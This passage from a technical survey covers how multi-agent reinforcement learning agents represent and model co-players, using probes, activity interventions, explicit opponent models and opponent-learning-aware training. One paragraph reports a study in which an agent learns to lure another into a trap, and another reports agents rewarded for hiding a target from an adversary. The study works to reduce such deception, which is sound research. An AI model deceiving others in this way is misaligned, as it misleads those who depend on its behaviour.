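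*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018) applied linear probes to agents that played Capture the Flag, in which two teams try to steal each other's flag. It also found single units that responded to whether a teammate was holding the opponents' flag, which is information about the teammate's situation rather than its mental state.

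### Three agents and three landmarks

A co-player's intended destination is closer to a mental state. Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) tested whether agents represent it in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, using a game in which three agents have to cover three landmarks. The agents lose reward for collisions and for the distance between each landmark and the agent nearest to it, so they do best by taking one landmark each. Each agent sees 14 numbers: its own velocity and position, and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other two agents. It has no memory and doesn't see the others' velocities, so it has to judge where they are going from a single snapshot.

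The researchers trained the agents for 100,000 episodes, froze their networks and recorded 4,000 more episodes of 25 steps each. For every step, they trained probes to predict from one agent's network activity which landmark another agent would cover at the end of the episode. In the extended version of the study (2022), probes on the first hidden layer were right 55 to 80 percent of the time, improving later in the episode. Probes on the raw observation and on the agent's own actions stayed near chance (33 percent). Probes on the second hidden layer were less accurate than those on the first, presumably because that layer's activity has more to do with the agent's own next action.

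It may seem odd that a probe on the observation does so badly when the observation contains everybody's position. But a linear probe can only add up its inputs, and this is not enough even to find the nearest landmark. Suppose an agent and two landmarks, A and B, are on a line:

| Agent | Landmark A | Landmark B | Nearest landmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| **−1** | −2 | 2 | A |
| **1** | 2 | −2 | A |
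| **−1** | 2 | −2 | B |
| **1** | −2 | 2 | B |

A linear score multiplies each position by a fixed weight and adds a constant. When the scores for the first two rows are added, the positions cancel out, leaving twice the constant. The last two rows give the same sum. A correct probe would need positive scores in the first two rows and negative scores in the last two, which is impossible because the sums are equal. A hidden layer can solve the problem because its units output zero for negative inputs. If $x$ is the agent's position and $a$ that of landmark A, one unit can compute $\max(0, x-a)$ and another $\max(0, a-x)$. Their sum is the distance from the agent to the landmark, and a linear probe can then compare distances.

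The first layer therefore makes something about the co-players easier to read, but that may not be their intentions. The probes did better than chance even at the first step, and the researchers suggest this may come from assuming that each agent goes to the closest landmark. An agent could learn this as a rule about behaviour. The probes' target is also just the landmark that a co-player ended up covering, so a co-player that changed course halfway would count as having intended its final landmark all along.

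Comparing the trained network with the same network before training would also help. Even a layer with random weights combines its inputs in ways that a linear probe on the observation cannot, so some of the improvement might not come from learning.

The accuracy stayed below 100 percent even at the end of an episode, when the co-players had usually reached their landmarks. Matiisen and colleagues suggest that an agent only has to work out whether its own landmark will be free, not which co-player will take which of the others.

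### Adaptation to training partners

These probe results come from agents trained in a modified way, because agents trained with the standard method developed favourite landmarks. In one run, agent 3 covered landmark 3 in 99 percent of successful episodes, so a probe could predict where it would go without any information about the current episode. The researchers therefore shuffled the order of the agents at the start of each episode, so that a given co-player did not always occupy the same place in another agent's observation.

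The favourites also suggested that the standard agents had adapted to each other and would do badly with anyone else. To test this, the researchers paired each agent with two programmed partners that always went straight to their own fixed landmarks, leaving one free. They called these partners "Sheldons", after a television character who insists on his spot on the couch. In the table, the first number is how often an agent covered a landmark in successful episodes with its training partners. The second is how often the team succeeded when the programmed partners left only that landmark free:

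| | Landmark 1 | Landmark 2 | Landmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | 74% / 65% | 25% / 42% | 1% / 3% |
| **Agent 2** | 25% / 28% | 75% / 75% | 0% / 2% |
| **Agent 3** | 1% / 5% | 0% / 2% | 99% / 78% |

Agent 3 and its training partners succeeded 48 percent of the time. With the programmed partners, Agent 3 did better when landmark 3, its usual target, was free, because these partners never failed to do their part. It almost always failed when a different landmark was free. Agent 3 could see where its partners were, but it had little reason to learn to respond to them because its training partners had nearly always left landmark 3 to it.

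Matiisen and colleagues tried three changes to the training. They shuffled the agents, used a single shared network for all three, or trained several networks for each position so that every agent met more varied partners. Averaged over five runs, the teams covered all three landmarks this often:

| Training method | With training partners | With programmed partners |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | 55% | 31% |
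| **Several networks per position** | 61% | 30% |
| **One shared network** | 33% | 38% |
| **Shuffled order** | 43% | 40% |

Training several networks per position did not help with the programmed partners, because these agents still developed favourites. Shuffling helped most, although the improvement over the standard method was only just statistically significant (P = 0.044). Even the shuffled agents, whose activity carried information about where others were going, failed in six out of ten episodes with completely predictable partners. Some of these failures have other causes, such as poor navigation or landmarks too close together to cover separately. But the failures show that good probe results don't guarantee that an agent can adapt to a new co-player.

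### Partners that work at different speeds

Matiisen and colleagues suggested training agents with a wide range of partners. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, did this in Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and serve soup. The learner, whose network had memory, played with a partner that could prepare ingredients or serve. The partner's speed at each job varied from episode to episode. The learner decided which job the partner did, but had to find out the speeds itself. Apart from some help early in training, it got reward only for delivered soup.

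When paired with partners whose speeds it had not encountered in training, the learner tended to give them the job they did faster. It delivered more soup than agents without memory or agents trained with only one partner. When a partner with the opposite strengths replaced the first one halfway through an episode, the learner reassigned the jobs and production recovered.

Linear probes could recover the partner's speeds from the learner's memory. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, but they improved as the learner and partner worked together. They did much worse on agents that had met equally varied partners but could not assign jobs. If the learner itself worked too fast, it settled on a policy that ignored the partner's abilities. Both findings fit the evolutionary models, in which knowledge about others spreads only where it improves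 a player's choices.

Agents trained with a single partner complicate this explanation, because their memory also carried information about new partners' speeds even though they had never needed to tell partners apart. It carried more of this information than the memory of agents that could not assign jobs. The single-partner agents' memory may simply have recorded events in the kitchen, and more happens there when the partner is fast. Information about a co-player can therefore be a by-product. A probe on the observations from the same period would have been a stricter comparison than one on random numbers, because it would have shown how much of this information the memory merely passed on.

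The learner's assignments show that it responds to something related to its partner's speed. But it might follow a rule such as "give the partner the other job if no soup has appeared for a while", without using the information that the probes found. For future work, Mon-Williams and colleagues propose transplanting the learner's memory from one episode into another to see whether it adapts faster to the same partner. This would come closer to testing whether the learner uses that information.

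### Changing the activity

A probe can show that a network represents something about another agent, but not that the policy uses that representation. Suppose a network contains two copies of the partner's speed, one that influences the agent's actions and one that has no effect. A probe may find either. Testing more partners doesn't help, because both copies change with the partner's speed. Showing that probe accuracy and reward rise together during training doesn't help either, since longer training could improve both independently. To test whether the policy uses a representation, researchers have to change it while keeping the rest of the situation the same, and see whether the agent acts differently.

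*Representational Geometry of Social Inference and Generalization in a Competitive Game*, by Ostrow, Yang and Seo, studies a network with memory trained to play matching pennies. In each round, two players each choose one of two pennies. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. The network trained against 310 programmed opponents of three kinds: some repeated a fixed pattern, some responded to recent choices and results, and some looked for biases in the network's choices. The opponent changed every 150 rounds without warning, and the network received only its own last choice and whether it had won. It adapted to new opponents within about 20 rounds and also did well against five kinds it had not faced in training.

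A linear classifier could tell from the network's activity which kind of training opponent it was facing, with 95 percent accuracy after 20 rounds and 100 percent after 50. The same classifier still worked when these opponents returned after 450 rounds against others. The researchers then moved the activity from the region for one opponent to the region for another:

$$s_{\text{new}} = s + W^{\top}(\hat{c} - W s).$$

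Here $s$ is the activity, $W$ contains the directions along which the network distinguishes opponents, and $\hat{c}$ is the desired position along those directions. Suppose two units have activities of 1 and 2, and there is a single direction, (0.6, 0.8). The current position along it is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. To move it to −1, the researchers would add −3.2 times the direction, which gives activities of −0.92 and −0.56. The position along the perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6), stays at −0.4.

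The researchers chose directions at right angles to the one that determines the network's next choice, so the change could affect play only through the network's later computations, rather than by altering the choice directly.

Ostrow's conference abstract *Neural Representations of Opponent Strategy Support the Adaptive Behavior of Recurrent Actor-Critics* (2022) reports that the network's reward fell to the level of random play after its representation of the opponent's strategy was changed. It concludes that the representation is necessary for adaptive behaviour. This is much better evidence that the network uses the representation than any probe result, but it doesn't show exactly what the policy uses it for. The change may have led the network to treat its opponent as a different one, or it may have disrupted the network's play in general.

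The fall to random reward fits both explanations, because a network that mistook one opponent for another could also win about half its rounds on average over many different pairs of opponents. A suitable pair could separate the explanations. If the network wins when the pennies match, it can win every round against an opponent that copies the network's previous choice by repeating itself, and every round against one that plays the opposite of that choice by switching each time. A network that mistook the copier for the other opponent would switch every time and lose every round, while one reduced to random play would still win half. A control change of the same size in an unrelated direction would also help.

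Results are more specific for networks that predict moves in board games. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* describes experiments in which altering the activity that represents the board shifted the predicted moves towards those that would be legal on the altered board, which general damage would not do. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that in games with several agents, one altered action changes what everyone does afterwards. Researchers therefore have to let the game continue after the change instead of examining only the next decision.

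Ostrow and colleagues also looked at how the network handled the 193 strategies it had not trained against. For 129 of them, its activity was close to its activity for a particular training opponent, while another 42 did not closely resemble anything from training. Much of the network's apparent understanding of new opponents could therefore come from recognizing a familiar type and reusing what it had learned about it.

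### Switching off units in cooperative agents

Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, trained pairs of mice and pairs of artificial agents to coordinate their actions within a short time window. Both the mice and the agents learned to wait for their partners. The agents' networks came to represent more information about the partner and developed units associated with the decisions to "hold" and to "proceed". Disrupting these units made the agents cooperate less well. The dissertation *Learning to work with others* adds that silencing units associated with waiting and silencing those associated with setting off changed behaviour in different ways, which makes general damage a less likely explanation for the poorer cooperation.

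However, these units may represent the agent's own decision. An agent that cannot wait will coordinate badly even if it has perfect information about its partner. To show that the policy uses information about the partner, researchers could alter only the partner's represented location. If the altered activity represents a distant partner as having arrived, the agent should set off too early.

Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, examined components of activity that vary together in two interacting agents. Disrupting these components substantially reduced the agents' social actions, which shows that the components matter for social behaviour. However, two agents can have similar activity because each responds to what the other does, without either representing what the other thinks.

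*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to make an agent less deceptive. In the game it used, a blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal. A red agent doesn't know, follows the blue one, and gets trapped if it reaches the wrong landmark. When the blue agent was rewarded for luring the red one into the trap, it learned to head for the wrong landmark first. The researchers then trained the blue agent further to make its internal activity more alike whether or not the red agent was in view. Although they still rewarded deception and penalised the blue agent for moving differently from before, it came to behave much like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive.

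This suggests that the deception depended on activity that distinguished the red agent's presence from its absence. But an agent that hardly responds to another's presence will also stop following a simple rule such as "if the red agent is near, visit the wrong landmark first", so the result doesn't show that the blue agent represented what the red agent believed. It is also weaker evidence of use than Ostrow and colleagues' experiment, because further training changes the network's weights and may have altered much more than the targeted activity.

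### From strategies to beliefs

The networks in these experiments represent where co-players end up, how fast they work or how they choose. None of these has to be a mental state. Speed is an ability, and an opponent that repeats a fixed pattern has no beliefs for the network to represent. In another version of the Overcooked experiment, the learner saw only its own square and what it was carrying. It still delivered an average of 9.4 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for an agent that had trained with a single partner. Because it never observed its partner, it must have adapted to the effects of the partner's work, as it might adapt to a slow oven. Ostrow describes a representation of an opponent's strategy as a rudimentary theory of mind. That is defensible if the term covers any internal model that helps to predict others, but not if it requires attributing beliefs or desires to them.

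To find a representation of a belief, researchers need situations in which the belief is false. In a contest like Standoff, they could train one probe to find where the large treat is and another to find where the opponent thinks it is. If the opponent is always right, both probes have the same correct answers and may read the same activity. The belief probe would have to still give the old location when the treat moves without the opponent seeing it.

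The researchers could then change the represented belief and nothing else. Suppose the large treat is in box 1, the small one is in box 2, and the opponent knows this. The agent should take the small treat, because the opponent will go to box 1. If the researchers alter the agent's activity so that it represents the opponent as believing the large treat is in box 2, the agent should take the large treat from box 1. None of the experiments above included such a test.

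Researchers could also test whether a network links cues to responses through one internal state, as in Whiten's argument about apes, or through separate behaviour rules. They could check whether all the cues produce the same internal state, and whether changing that state alters all the responses. If the network had learned separate rules, changing one would alter only one response to one cue.

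## Agents given an explicit model of others

Researchers can build a representation of co-players into an agent instead of searching a trained network for one. They decide which part of the agent represents a co-player's goals or knowledge, what information this part receives and how the policy uses the result. They then know where the model is, but not whether it helps, since a plain network with memory might learn just as much from the same experience. Agents with an explicit model are also usually trained to predict what others do or believe, and this extra training could improve the network even if the policy made little use of the predictions.

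### A network that watches and predicts

ToMnet, the network that Rabinowitz and colleagues trained to predict other agents' behaviour, has three parts. The character net reads records of an agent's past episodes, turns each into a list of numbers and adds the lists together. The sum, $e_{\text{char}}$, summarises what this agent is generally like. The mental state net reads what the agent has done so far in the current episode, together with $e_{\text{char}}$, and produces a second summary, $e_{\text{mental}}$. The prediction net combines both with the current state $x_t$ to estimate how likely the agent is to take each action $a$:

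$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid x_t, e_{\text{char}}, e_{\text{mental}}).$$

ToMnet's three parts train together on many different agents, so it learns what these agents have in common and how to draw conclusions about a new agent from a few observations.

The simplest experiment used agents that moved at random, each with its own fixed probabilities for five actions. In one population, nearly every agent strongly favoured one action, while in another the preferences were weak. If an observer sees a new agent go left once, then by Bayes' rule the chance that it goes left next time rises from 20 to 96 percent in the first population, but only to 25 percent in the second. ToMnet learned to make predictions close to these.

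Later experiments used reinforcement learning agents that observed only part of their grid. ToMnet received the whole grid as input and learned to predict that the agents would act on outdated information, and so passed a version of the Sally–Anne test. Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained it to report where an agent believed the objects to be. They could check its answers because they had trained the agents to estimate the objects' locations.

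When ToMnet only predicted actions, it might have learned the rule that short-sighted agents go to where they last saw an object. When it reported beliefs, it had been trained on the correct answers, so its success doesn't show that a network would work out beliefs without them. ToMnet also never acts. The agents it watched were alone in their grids and could not react to it or try to mislead it. An agent that plays has to draw conclusions about others during the game, often with a worse view, and those conclusions help it only if they improve its choices.

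### Using one's own policy as the model

One way to give a playing agent a model of others is to let it use its own policy. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did this for games in which each player has a hidden goal. The agent's network receives the state of the game $s$, the agent's own goal $z_{\text{self}}$ and an estimate of the other's goal $\tilde{z}_{\text{other}}$. To interpret the other's moves, the agent runs the same network with the roles exchanged:

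$$\text{acting: } f(s_{\text{self}}, z_{\text{self}}, \tilde{z}_{\text{other}}) \qquad \text{inferring: } f(s_{\text{other}}, \tilde{z}_{\text{other}}, z_{\text{self}}).$$

Suppose each player has to collect coins of a certain colour, and an agent's partner steps left. In the partner's position, the agent's own network would step left with a probability of 80 percent if its assigned colour were blue, and 10 percent if it were red or orange. The agent therefore shifts its estimate of the partner's colour towards blue. After each move, it makes ten small corrections to this estimate without changing the network's weights.

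In the coin game, two agents share a grid with four coins in each of three colours, and each agent has ten moves. Their joint reward is the sum of the squared numbers of coins they collect in the two agents' colours, minus the squared number they collect in the third colour. Collecting all eight coins in their own two colours earns 16 + 16 = 32, while collecting all twelve coins earns 16 + 16 − 16 = 16. An agent that knows only its own colour can safely take four coins, and one that also knows its partner's colour can safely take eight.

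Agents that inferred the goal in this way earned more than three other types of agent. The first had the same network but did not estimate the partner's goal. The second also learned to predict the partner's next action, and the third used a separate network for that prediction. All three had memory and two were trained to predict the partner, so neither memory nor prediction training explains the difference. This is some of the clearest evidence that an explicit model helps, but the game suits the method unusually well. Raileanu and colleagues told the agents which goals were possible, and each agent had learned in the same way as its partner, so its own policy was a good guide to its partner's. Both players also saw the whole grid, so neither could have a false belief about where the coins were.

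Natural selection may have favoured the same shortcut. *The complexity of understanding others as the evolutionary origin of empathy* (Mafessoni and Lachmann, 2019) models a population in which individuals sometimes respond to events themselves and sometimes watch another individual respond. An observer benefits from responding correctly to what the other is about to do. Some observers inherit fixed responses, some learn by watching, and some simulate the other individual, using what they learned from being in the same situation.

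Simulators have an advantage because individuals usually have more experience of acting than of observing. If an individual learns at speed $L$ and the environment changes $c$ times in an average lifetime, the share of the possible benefit that it gets is

$$\frac{L}{1 + c + L}.$$

Suppose individuals spend a tenth of their time observing, so that $L$ is 5 for what they learn by watching and 45 for what they learn by acting:

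| Strategy | Stable environment | Nine changes per lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed responses** | 100% | 10% |
| **Learning by watching** | 83% | 33% |
| **Simulating** | up to 98% | up to 82% |

Simulators don't quite reach these figures because they sometimes copy others by accident. A simulator predicts another individual's action by activating the circuits it would use to perform that action itself, and it sometimes fails to suppress the action, much as people yawn when they see others yawn. In the model, such copying persisted in up to 2 percent of interactions, although it was harmful and selection could have strengthened the suppression. A weaker simulation would be less accurate, and an observer can't know which action to suppress until it has simulated it. Mafessoni and Lachmann suggest that emotional contagion began as a side effect of this kind, and that selection later turned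 it into empathy where helping relatives was advantageous.

Raileanu and colleagues' agents can't make this mistake, because the software calculates the simulated action separately and never carries it out. But both kinds of simulator misjudge anyone unlike them. In the evolutionary model, differences between individuals narrowed the conditions that favoured simulation. They also slowed learning by observation, because observers had to learn about more kinds of individual, so simulation was still favoured where the environment changed often and chances to observe others were rare.

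### Keeping track of what others know

In the coin game, agents have to infer only what their partner wants. *Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Neubig and Bisk, 2022) introduces a game, SymmToM, in which agents have to keep track of what others know. Three or four agents move around a grid, and each starts with some pieces of information. On every turn, an agent can say one piece, which only agents in neighbouring cells hear. Agents earn reward for hearing something new and for telling others something they don't know. An agent that has collected every piece can go to its base for a large extra reward, but then forgets everything it learned from others. Every agent sees the whole grid, so it may see two others meet without hearing what they say.

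The explicit model is a table with a row for each piece of information and a column for each agent. Fixed rules update it. For example, if Ann says a piece of information next to Ben, the table records that Ben knows it, and if Ben reaches his base with every piece, his knowledge resets to what it was at the start. The policy receives this table along with its normal observation. For conversations the agent can't hear, one version assumes nobody said anything, another assumes each speaker chose the piece that the fewest listeners knew, and a third learns to estimate what was said.

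Sclar and colleagues tested these agents in twelve settings against agents with no memory, agents with an ordinary memory network, and agents given the true table. Agents with the best explicit model earned 42 percent more reward on average than those with the ordinary memory network, and did worse than them in only one setting. The version that learned to estimate unheard conversations did no better than the versions with a fixed assumption, and sometimes did much worse.

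However, the table also lists what the agent itself knows, which an ordinary network has to remember without help. Some of the 42 percent may therefore come from a better record of the agent's own knowledge rather than from modelling others. To separate the two effects, researchers could give both kinds of agent a reliable record of their own knowledge but give only one kind the columns for other agents.

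Agents with explicit models still earned much less than agents given the true table of what others knew. Agents with the true table earned 127 percent more than agents without memory, but they didn't play well. When there were more pieces of information than agents, a simple hand-written routine earned 92 percent more than they did on average. It sent every agent to the middle of the grid, had them take turns saying everything they knew, and then sent them to their bases. Much of the agents' shortfall therefore came from using the knowledge poorly.

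The agents' results in individual tests were also uneven. They generally failed tests of remembering what they had heard and of inferring what two distant agents had told each other. But they succeeded about 75 percent of the time in a test meant to require second-order reasoning, perhaps because another agent's movements guided them. An agent can evidently pass such a test without mastering the simpler steps.

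### Reward for predicting beliefs

Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, made the prediction of others' beliefs part of the agent's reward:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda \, E,$$

where $E$ is the agent's average error in predicting what the others believe, and $\lambda$ determines how much this matters. One part of each agent's network states its beliefs about the game, and another part predicts what the other agents' networks will state. Because the error reduces the reward, the agent has a reason to seek out situations in which others' beliefs are easy to predict, for instance by keeping them in view. Oguntola and colleagues call this second-order prediction, but in the numbering used here it is first-order, since it concerns what others believe about the world.

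They tested it in a game of deception with two landmarks, one of which is the target. A team of two wants one member to be close to the target and an adversary to stay away from it. The team members receive a clue based on their distances to the target, while the adversary has to work out which landmark it is from their movements. These were the average rewards:

| Belief training | Who gets the extra reward | Team | Adversary |
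|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | Nobody | 1.89 | −15.32 |
| **Everyone** | Nobody | 2.21 | −15.17 |
| **Everyone** | Team | 2.76 | −17.78 |
| **Everyone** | Adversary | 1.64 | −14.01 |

Each side did better when it was the side rewarded for predicting beliefs. With this reward, team members sometimes swapped landmarks during an episode, and the adversary moved more decisively towards one landmark. The same training thus helped the team hide the target and the adversary find it, as one would expect from the evolutionary models of deceivers and investigators.

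Training the agents only to state their own beliefs raised the team's reward by 0.32, and rewarding them for predicting others' beliefs added another 0.55. Oguntola and colleagues call these results preliminary because they come from one simple game and five training runs. The study also did not compare these agents with agents rewarded for predicting something else, such as where the others will move next. That reward would also encourage agents to watch each other, so the benefit may not depend on beliefs.

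### Choosing a policy for an unknown partner

An agent trained with many partners often learns a compromise strategy that works tolerably with all of them. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (February 2026), Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues instead train several specialised policies for the cooking game Overcooked and use a model of the partner to choose between them.

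The method first groups the training partners by similarity. Two pairs of agents are similar if they still do well after exchanging partners. If each pair normally earns 100 points and the two mixed pairs earn 80 and 60, the original pairs have a similarity of (80 + 60) / (100 + 100) = 0.7. The researchers train a separate policy to work with each group. They also train one network on each group's behaviour, and a general network on all groups together, to predict which of 44 listed intentions the partner has, such as picking up an onion or putting it in the pot. During play, the agent finds the group whose network makes predictions closest to those of the general network, and uses the policy for that group.

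Ni and colleagues tested the method with partners from separate training runs. When the agents could see everything, it did at least as well in six of seven kitchens as a single policy trained with all the training partners. Under partial observability, it did so in all seven. In the most difficult kitchen, its lead grew when the researchers trained with more partners.

In a simpler game, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four signals, from which he has to guess the number. Each pair that trains together develops its own code, and there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 codes that give every number a different signal. A Bob who trains with many Alices has to work out which code a new one is using. In the experiment, a single Bob policy increasingly failed to do this as the number of Alices grew, whereas the agent that chose among specialised policies could still adapt.

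Recognising intentions may not have been essential to this success. When the researchers replaced the 44 intentions with the game's six basic actions, such as moving in one direction, average scores were only slightly lower. To choose the right policy, an agent needs to recognise a familiar kind of partner, and it can do much of this from the partner's movements alone.

### What the model should predict

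Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (May 2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the most useful thing to predict about an opponent depends on the game. In rock-paper-scissors it is the next move, while in chess it also helps to anticipate later positions. Their method trains four networks with memory to predict, respectively, the opponent's next action, what the opponent currently observes, a future state of the game, and the agent's own future reward. A further layer learns from the policy's performance how to weight the four networks. The networks need the correct answers only during training.

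The researchers tested the method in a simplified poker game, a chase between predators and prey, a foraging game and a football scenario with six opponents. The method matched or outperformed three methods that make a fixed kind of prediction in most cases. In poker, the networks for the opponent's observations, which include its hidden card, and for the future state had the most influence. In two of the other games, the network for the agent's own future reward mattered most.

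Future reward depends on what the opponent does, but it is not a mental state of the opponent. A linear probe could identify the opponent more accurately from this network's activity than from the activity of the same network with random weights. The agent had therefore learned something about its opponents, but only what affected its own success, and learning that doesn't require a concept of the opponent's intention.

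Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues also included an agent without an opponent model, but it had no memory, so its lower scores don't show that an explicit model is better than memory alone. They also trained one larger network, with as many parameters as the four separate networks combined, to make all four predictions at once. In the foraging game where they tried it, it did worse than the separate networks, even though it had memory and the same extra training. Both agents in this comparison had a model of the opponent, however, so the result doesn't show how either would do without one.

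### Better training or better information during play

An explicit model of others can help an agent by making training more effective or by providing useful information during play. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2027) separated these two effects by training agents with a model and then switching it off.

The agents compete for food on a grid and can see only a few cells around them. A model of the opponent takes up to 50 past observations and produces a map of where the opponent is probably heading. After each game, the software labels the opponent's earlier steps with the food it eventually reached, and the model trains on these labels. The policy receives the map as an extra layer of its view of the grid. The model had to be trained before the policy, because a policy that first encountered random maps learned to ignore them permanently.

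On a map with seven widely spaced pieces of food, the agents with a model had the following lead over otherwise similar agents, in pieces of food per game. In the last column, the researchers blanked the map of the opponent's destination during the test:

| Training | Vision | Lead with the model | Lead with the model blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three-step** | 2 cells | 0.64 | −0.47 |
| **Three-step** | 5 cells | 0.41 | −0.07 |
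| **One-step** | 2 cells | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| **One-step** | 5 cells | 1.50 | 0.84 |

In three-step training, the agent updates its estimates using the next three rewards. Agents trained this way did well even without a model. Those with a model did better, but their lead disappeared when the researchers blanked the map, so their policy had relied on the map during play. In one-step training, the agent uses only the next reward, and agents without a model often learned badly. Agents trained with a model kept some of their lead without the map, so the model had also helped them learn a better policy.

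The model gave well-trained agents almost no advantage against an opponent that pursued the learner and took the food closest to the learner. This opponent's destination depends on where the learner goes, which the learner already knows. The advantage was also small on a map with food close together, because an agent that lost one piece could quickly find another.

These figures need some caution. Blanking the map gives the policy an input that never occurred in training, which may disrupt its play as well as remove information. The agents without a model also had no access to the past observations that the model used. When Petran and Edelkamp gave both kinds of agent a running estimate of where the food and the opponent were, the average lead of the agents with a model fell from 0.96 to 0.04 with the wider vision, and from 0.90 to 0.60 with the narrower one. With the wider vision, remembering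 where things were was therefore almost as useful as inferring where the opponent was going. They didn't test an agent with a general memory network, and they trained only three agents per condition.

### Beliefs and desires as separate channels

The most careful comparison between an explicit model and extra training comes from a network that, like ToMnet, observes agents but does not act. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated pedestrians who choose among 24 places in six categories, such as places to eat. Each pedestrian has stable preferences, and some wrongly believe that certain places are closed. The network predicts a pedestrian's destination from their past walks and the beginning of the current one.

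In the full model, one part estimates how much the pedestrian wants to go to each place, and another estimates which places they think are open. The part that predicts the destination receives only these estimates and the current walk. A control network learned from the same correct answers about desires and beliefs, but its destination predictor could use everything the network had extracted from past walks. The networks predicted the destination correctly this often after half the walk, when pedestrians had combinations of false beliefs that were not in the training data:

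| Network | Familiar pedestrians | New pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| **Current walk only** | 25.8% | 27.5% |
| **With past walks** | 26.3% | 28.3% |
| **With past walks and training on desires and beliefs** | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| **With predictions based on explicit desires and beliefs** | 34.4% | 38.0% |

Training on desires and beliefs added at most two points, while making the network predict from its explicit estimates added another six to nine. Most of the gain in this experiment therefore came from the model's structure rather than the extra training signal.

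But the gain didn't depend on representing beliefs. Doering and colleagues also trained a version without the belief estimates, which came within one percentage point of the full model's accuracy in their standard tests. A version without desires did much worse. The explicit structure may have helped mainly by reducing a long history to a short summary of what each pedestrian liked, leaving the network less opportunity to memorise irrelevant details of the training data.

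The network was also poor at recognising false beliefs. It scored 33 percent at finding the places a pedestrian wrongly thought were closed, on a measure called F1 that combines how many of these places it found with how many of its answers were right. Calling every place open would score zero, as the researchers note, but calling every place closed would score roughly 20 to 30 percent, because pedestrians with false beliefs held three to five of them.

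Because the model has a separate channel for beliefs, researchers can change a belief and see how the prediction changes. When Doering and colleagues marked a pedestrian's actual destination as closed, the network assigned it a lower probability. In the simulation, a pedestrian who wants to eat and thinks one café is closed chooses another place to eat. The network's predicted probabilities for such alternatives rose on average, but not consistently across cases.

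## How inferring and influencing a learning partner can lead to cooperation

An agent's model of what its co-player wants or will do next goes out of date if the co-player is still learning. The agent's behavior partly determines what the co-player learns. In a mixed-motive interaction, the agent could use this influence either to exploit the co-player or to teach it to cooperate, and agents have done both in experiments.

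### Why independent learners end up defecting

Most of these experiments use an iterated prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the co-player 2:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1 | −1 |
| **Defect** | 2 | 0 |

Suppose Mia and Jon play many rounds. Jon cooperates with probability $q$, whatever Mia does. Mia cooperates with probability $a$ after he has defected and $a + r$ after he has cooperated, so $r$ measures how strongly she reciprocates. Their average payoffs per round are then

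$$V_{\text{Mia}} = 2q - (a + rq) \qquad V_{\text{Jon}} = 2(a + rq) - q.$$

Each time Jon cooperates, he loses 1 point and raises Mia's chance of cooperating in the next round by $r$, which is worth $2r$ points to him on average. Cooperation therefore benefits him only if $r$ is above one half.

A naive learner changes its policy to earn more against its co-player's current policy, as if that policy would never change. If Mia and Jon start with random policies, $r$ is usually too low, so Jon learns to defect. Mia learns to reciprocate less, because she loses a point each time she does it. She doesn't account for the fact that reciprocating could have taught Jon to cooperate. Once both always defect, neither can gain by changing alone. Two tit-for-tat players are also in equilibrium, and earn 1 point each per round, but naive learners rarely reach that equilibrium.

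### Anticipating how the co-player will learn

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, designed a learning rule, LOLA, that takes this missing effect into account. A LOLA agent imagines that its co-player is about to take one naive learning step, and considers how its own policy would change that step. Let $\theta_1$ be the numbers that determine the agent's policy and $\theta_2$ those that determine the co-player's, and let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the rewards they can expect. The agent changes its policy by

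$$\Delta\theta_1 = \delta\left[\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 + \eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2\right],$$

where $\delta$ is the size of its own learning step and $\eta$ the size of the step it expects from the co-player. A naive learner uses only the part before the plus sign. The rest multiplies how much the agent would gain from a change in the co-player's policy by how much the agent can affect the direction of that change.

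Suppose Jon cooperates half of the time, Mia doesn't reciprocate yet ($r = 0$), and $\eta$ is 0.5. As a naive learner, Mia would calculate that raising $r$ changes her payoff at a rate of −0.5, so she would not reciprocate. As a LOLA agent, she also considers how $r$ affects Jon's learning. His cooperation is worth 2 to her, and raising $r$ increases his incentive to cooperate at a rate of 2. Multiplying these by $\eta$ adds 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 2, for a total of 1.5, so she learns to reciprocate more. Once $r$ is above one half, Jon learns to cooperate.

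Foerster and colleagues used payoffs that are all 2 points lower than those above, which doesn't change the game, so the scores here have 2 points added. Two naive learners averaged 0.02 points per round at the end of 50 training runs, and two LOLA agents averaged 0.94, mostly by playing something like tit-for-tat. In another comparison, a LOLA agent got 0.72 points and its naive partner got 0.46. When an agent that expected its co-player to use LOLA played against a LOLA agent, it had no advantage, and both earned less than two ordinary LOLA agents did. These results show no sign of an arms race towards ever deeper anticipation, although the researchers tested only one further step.

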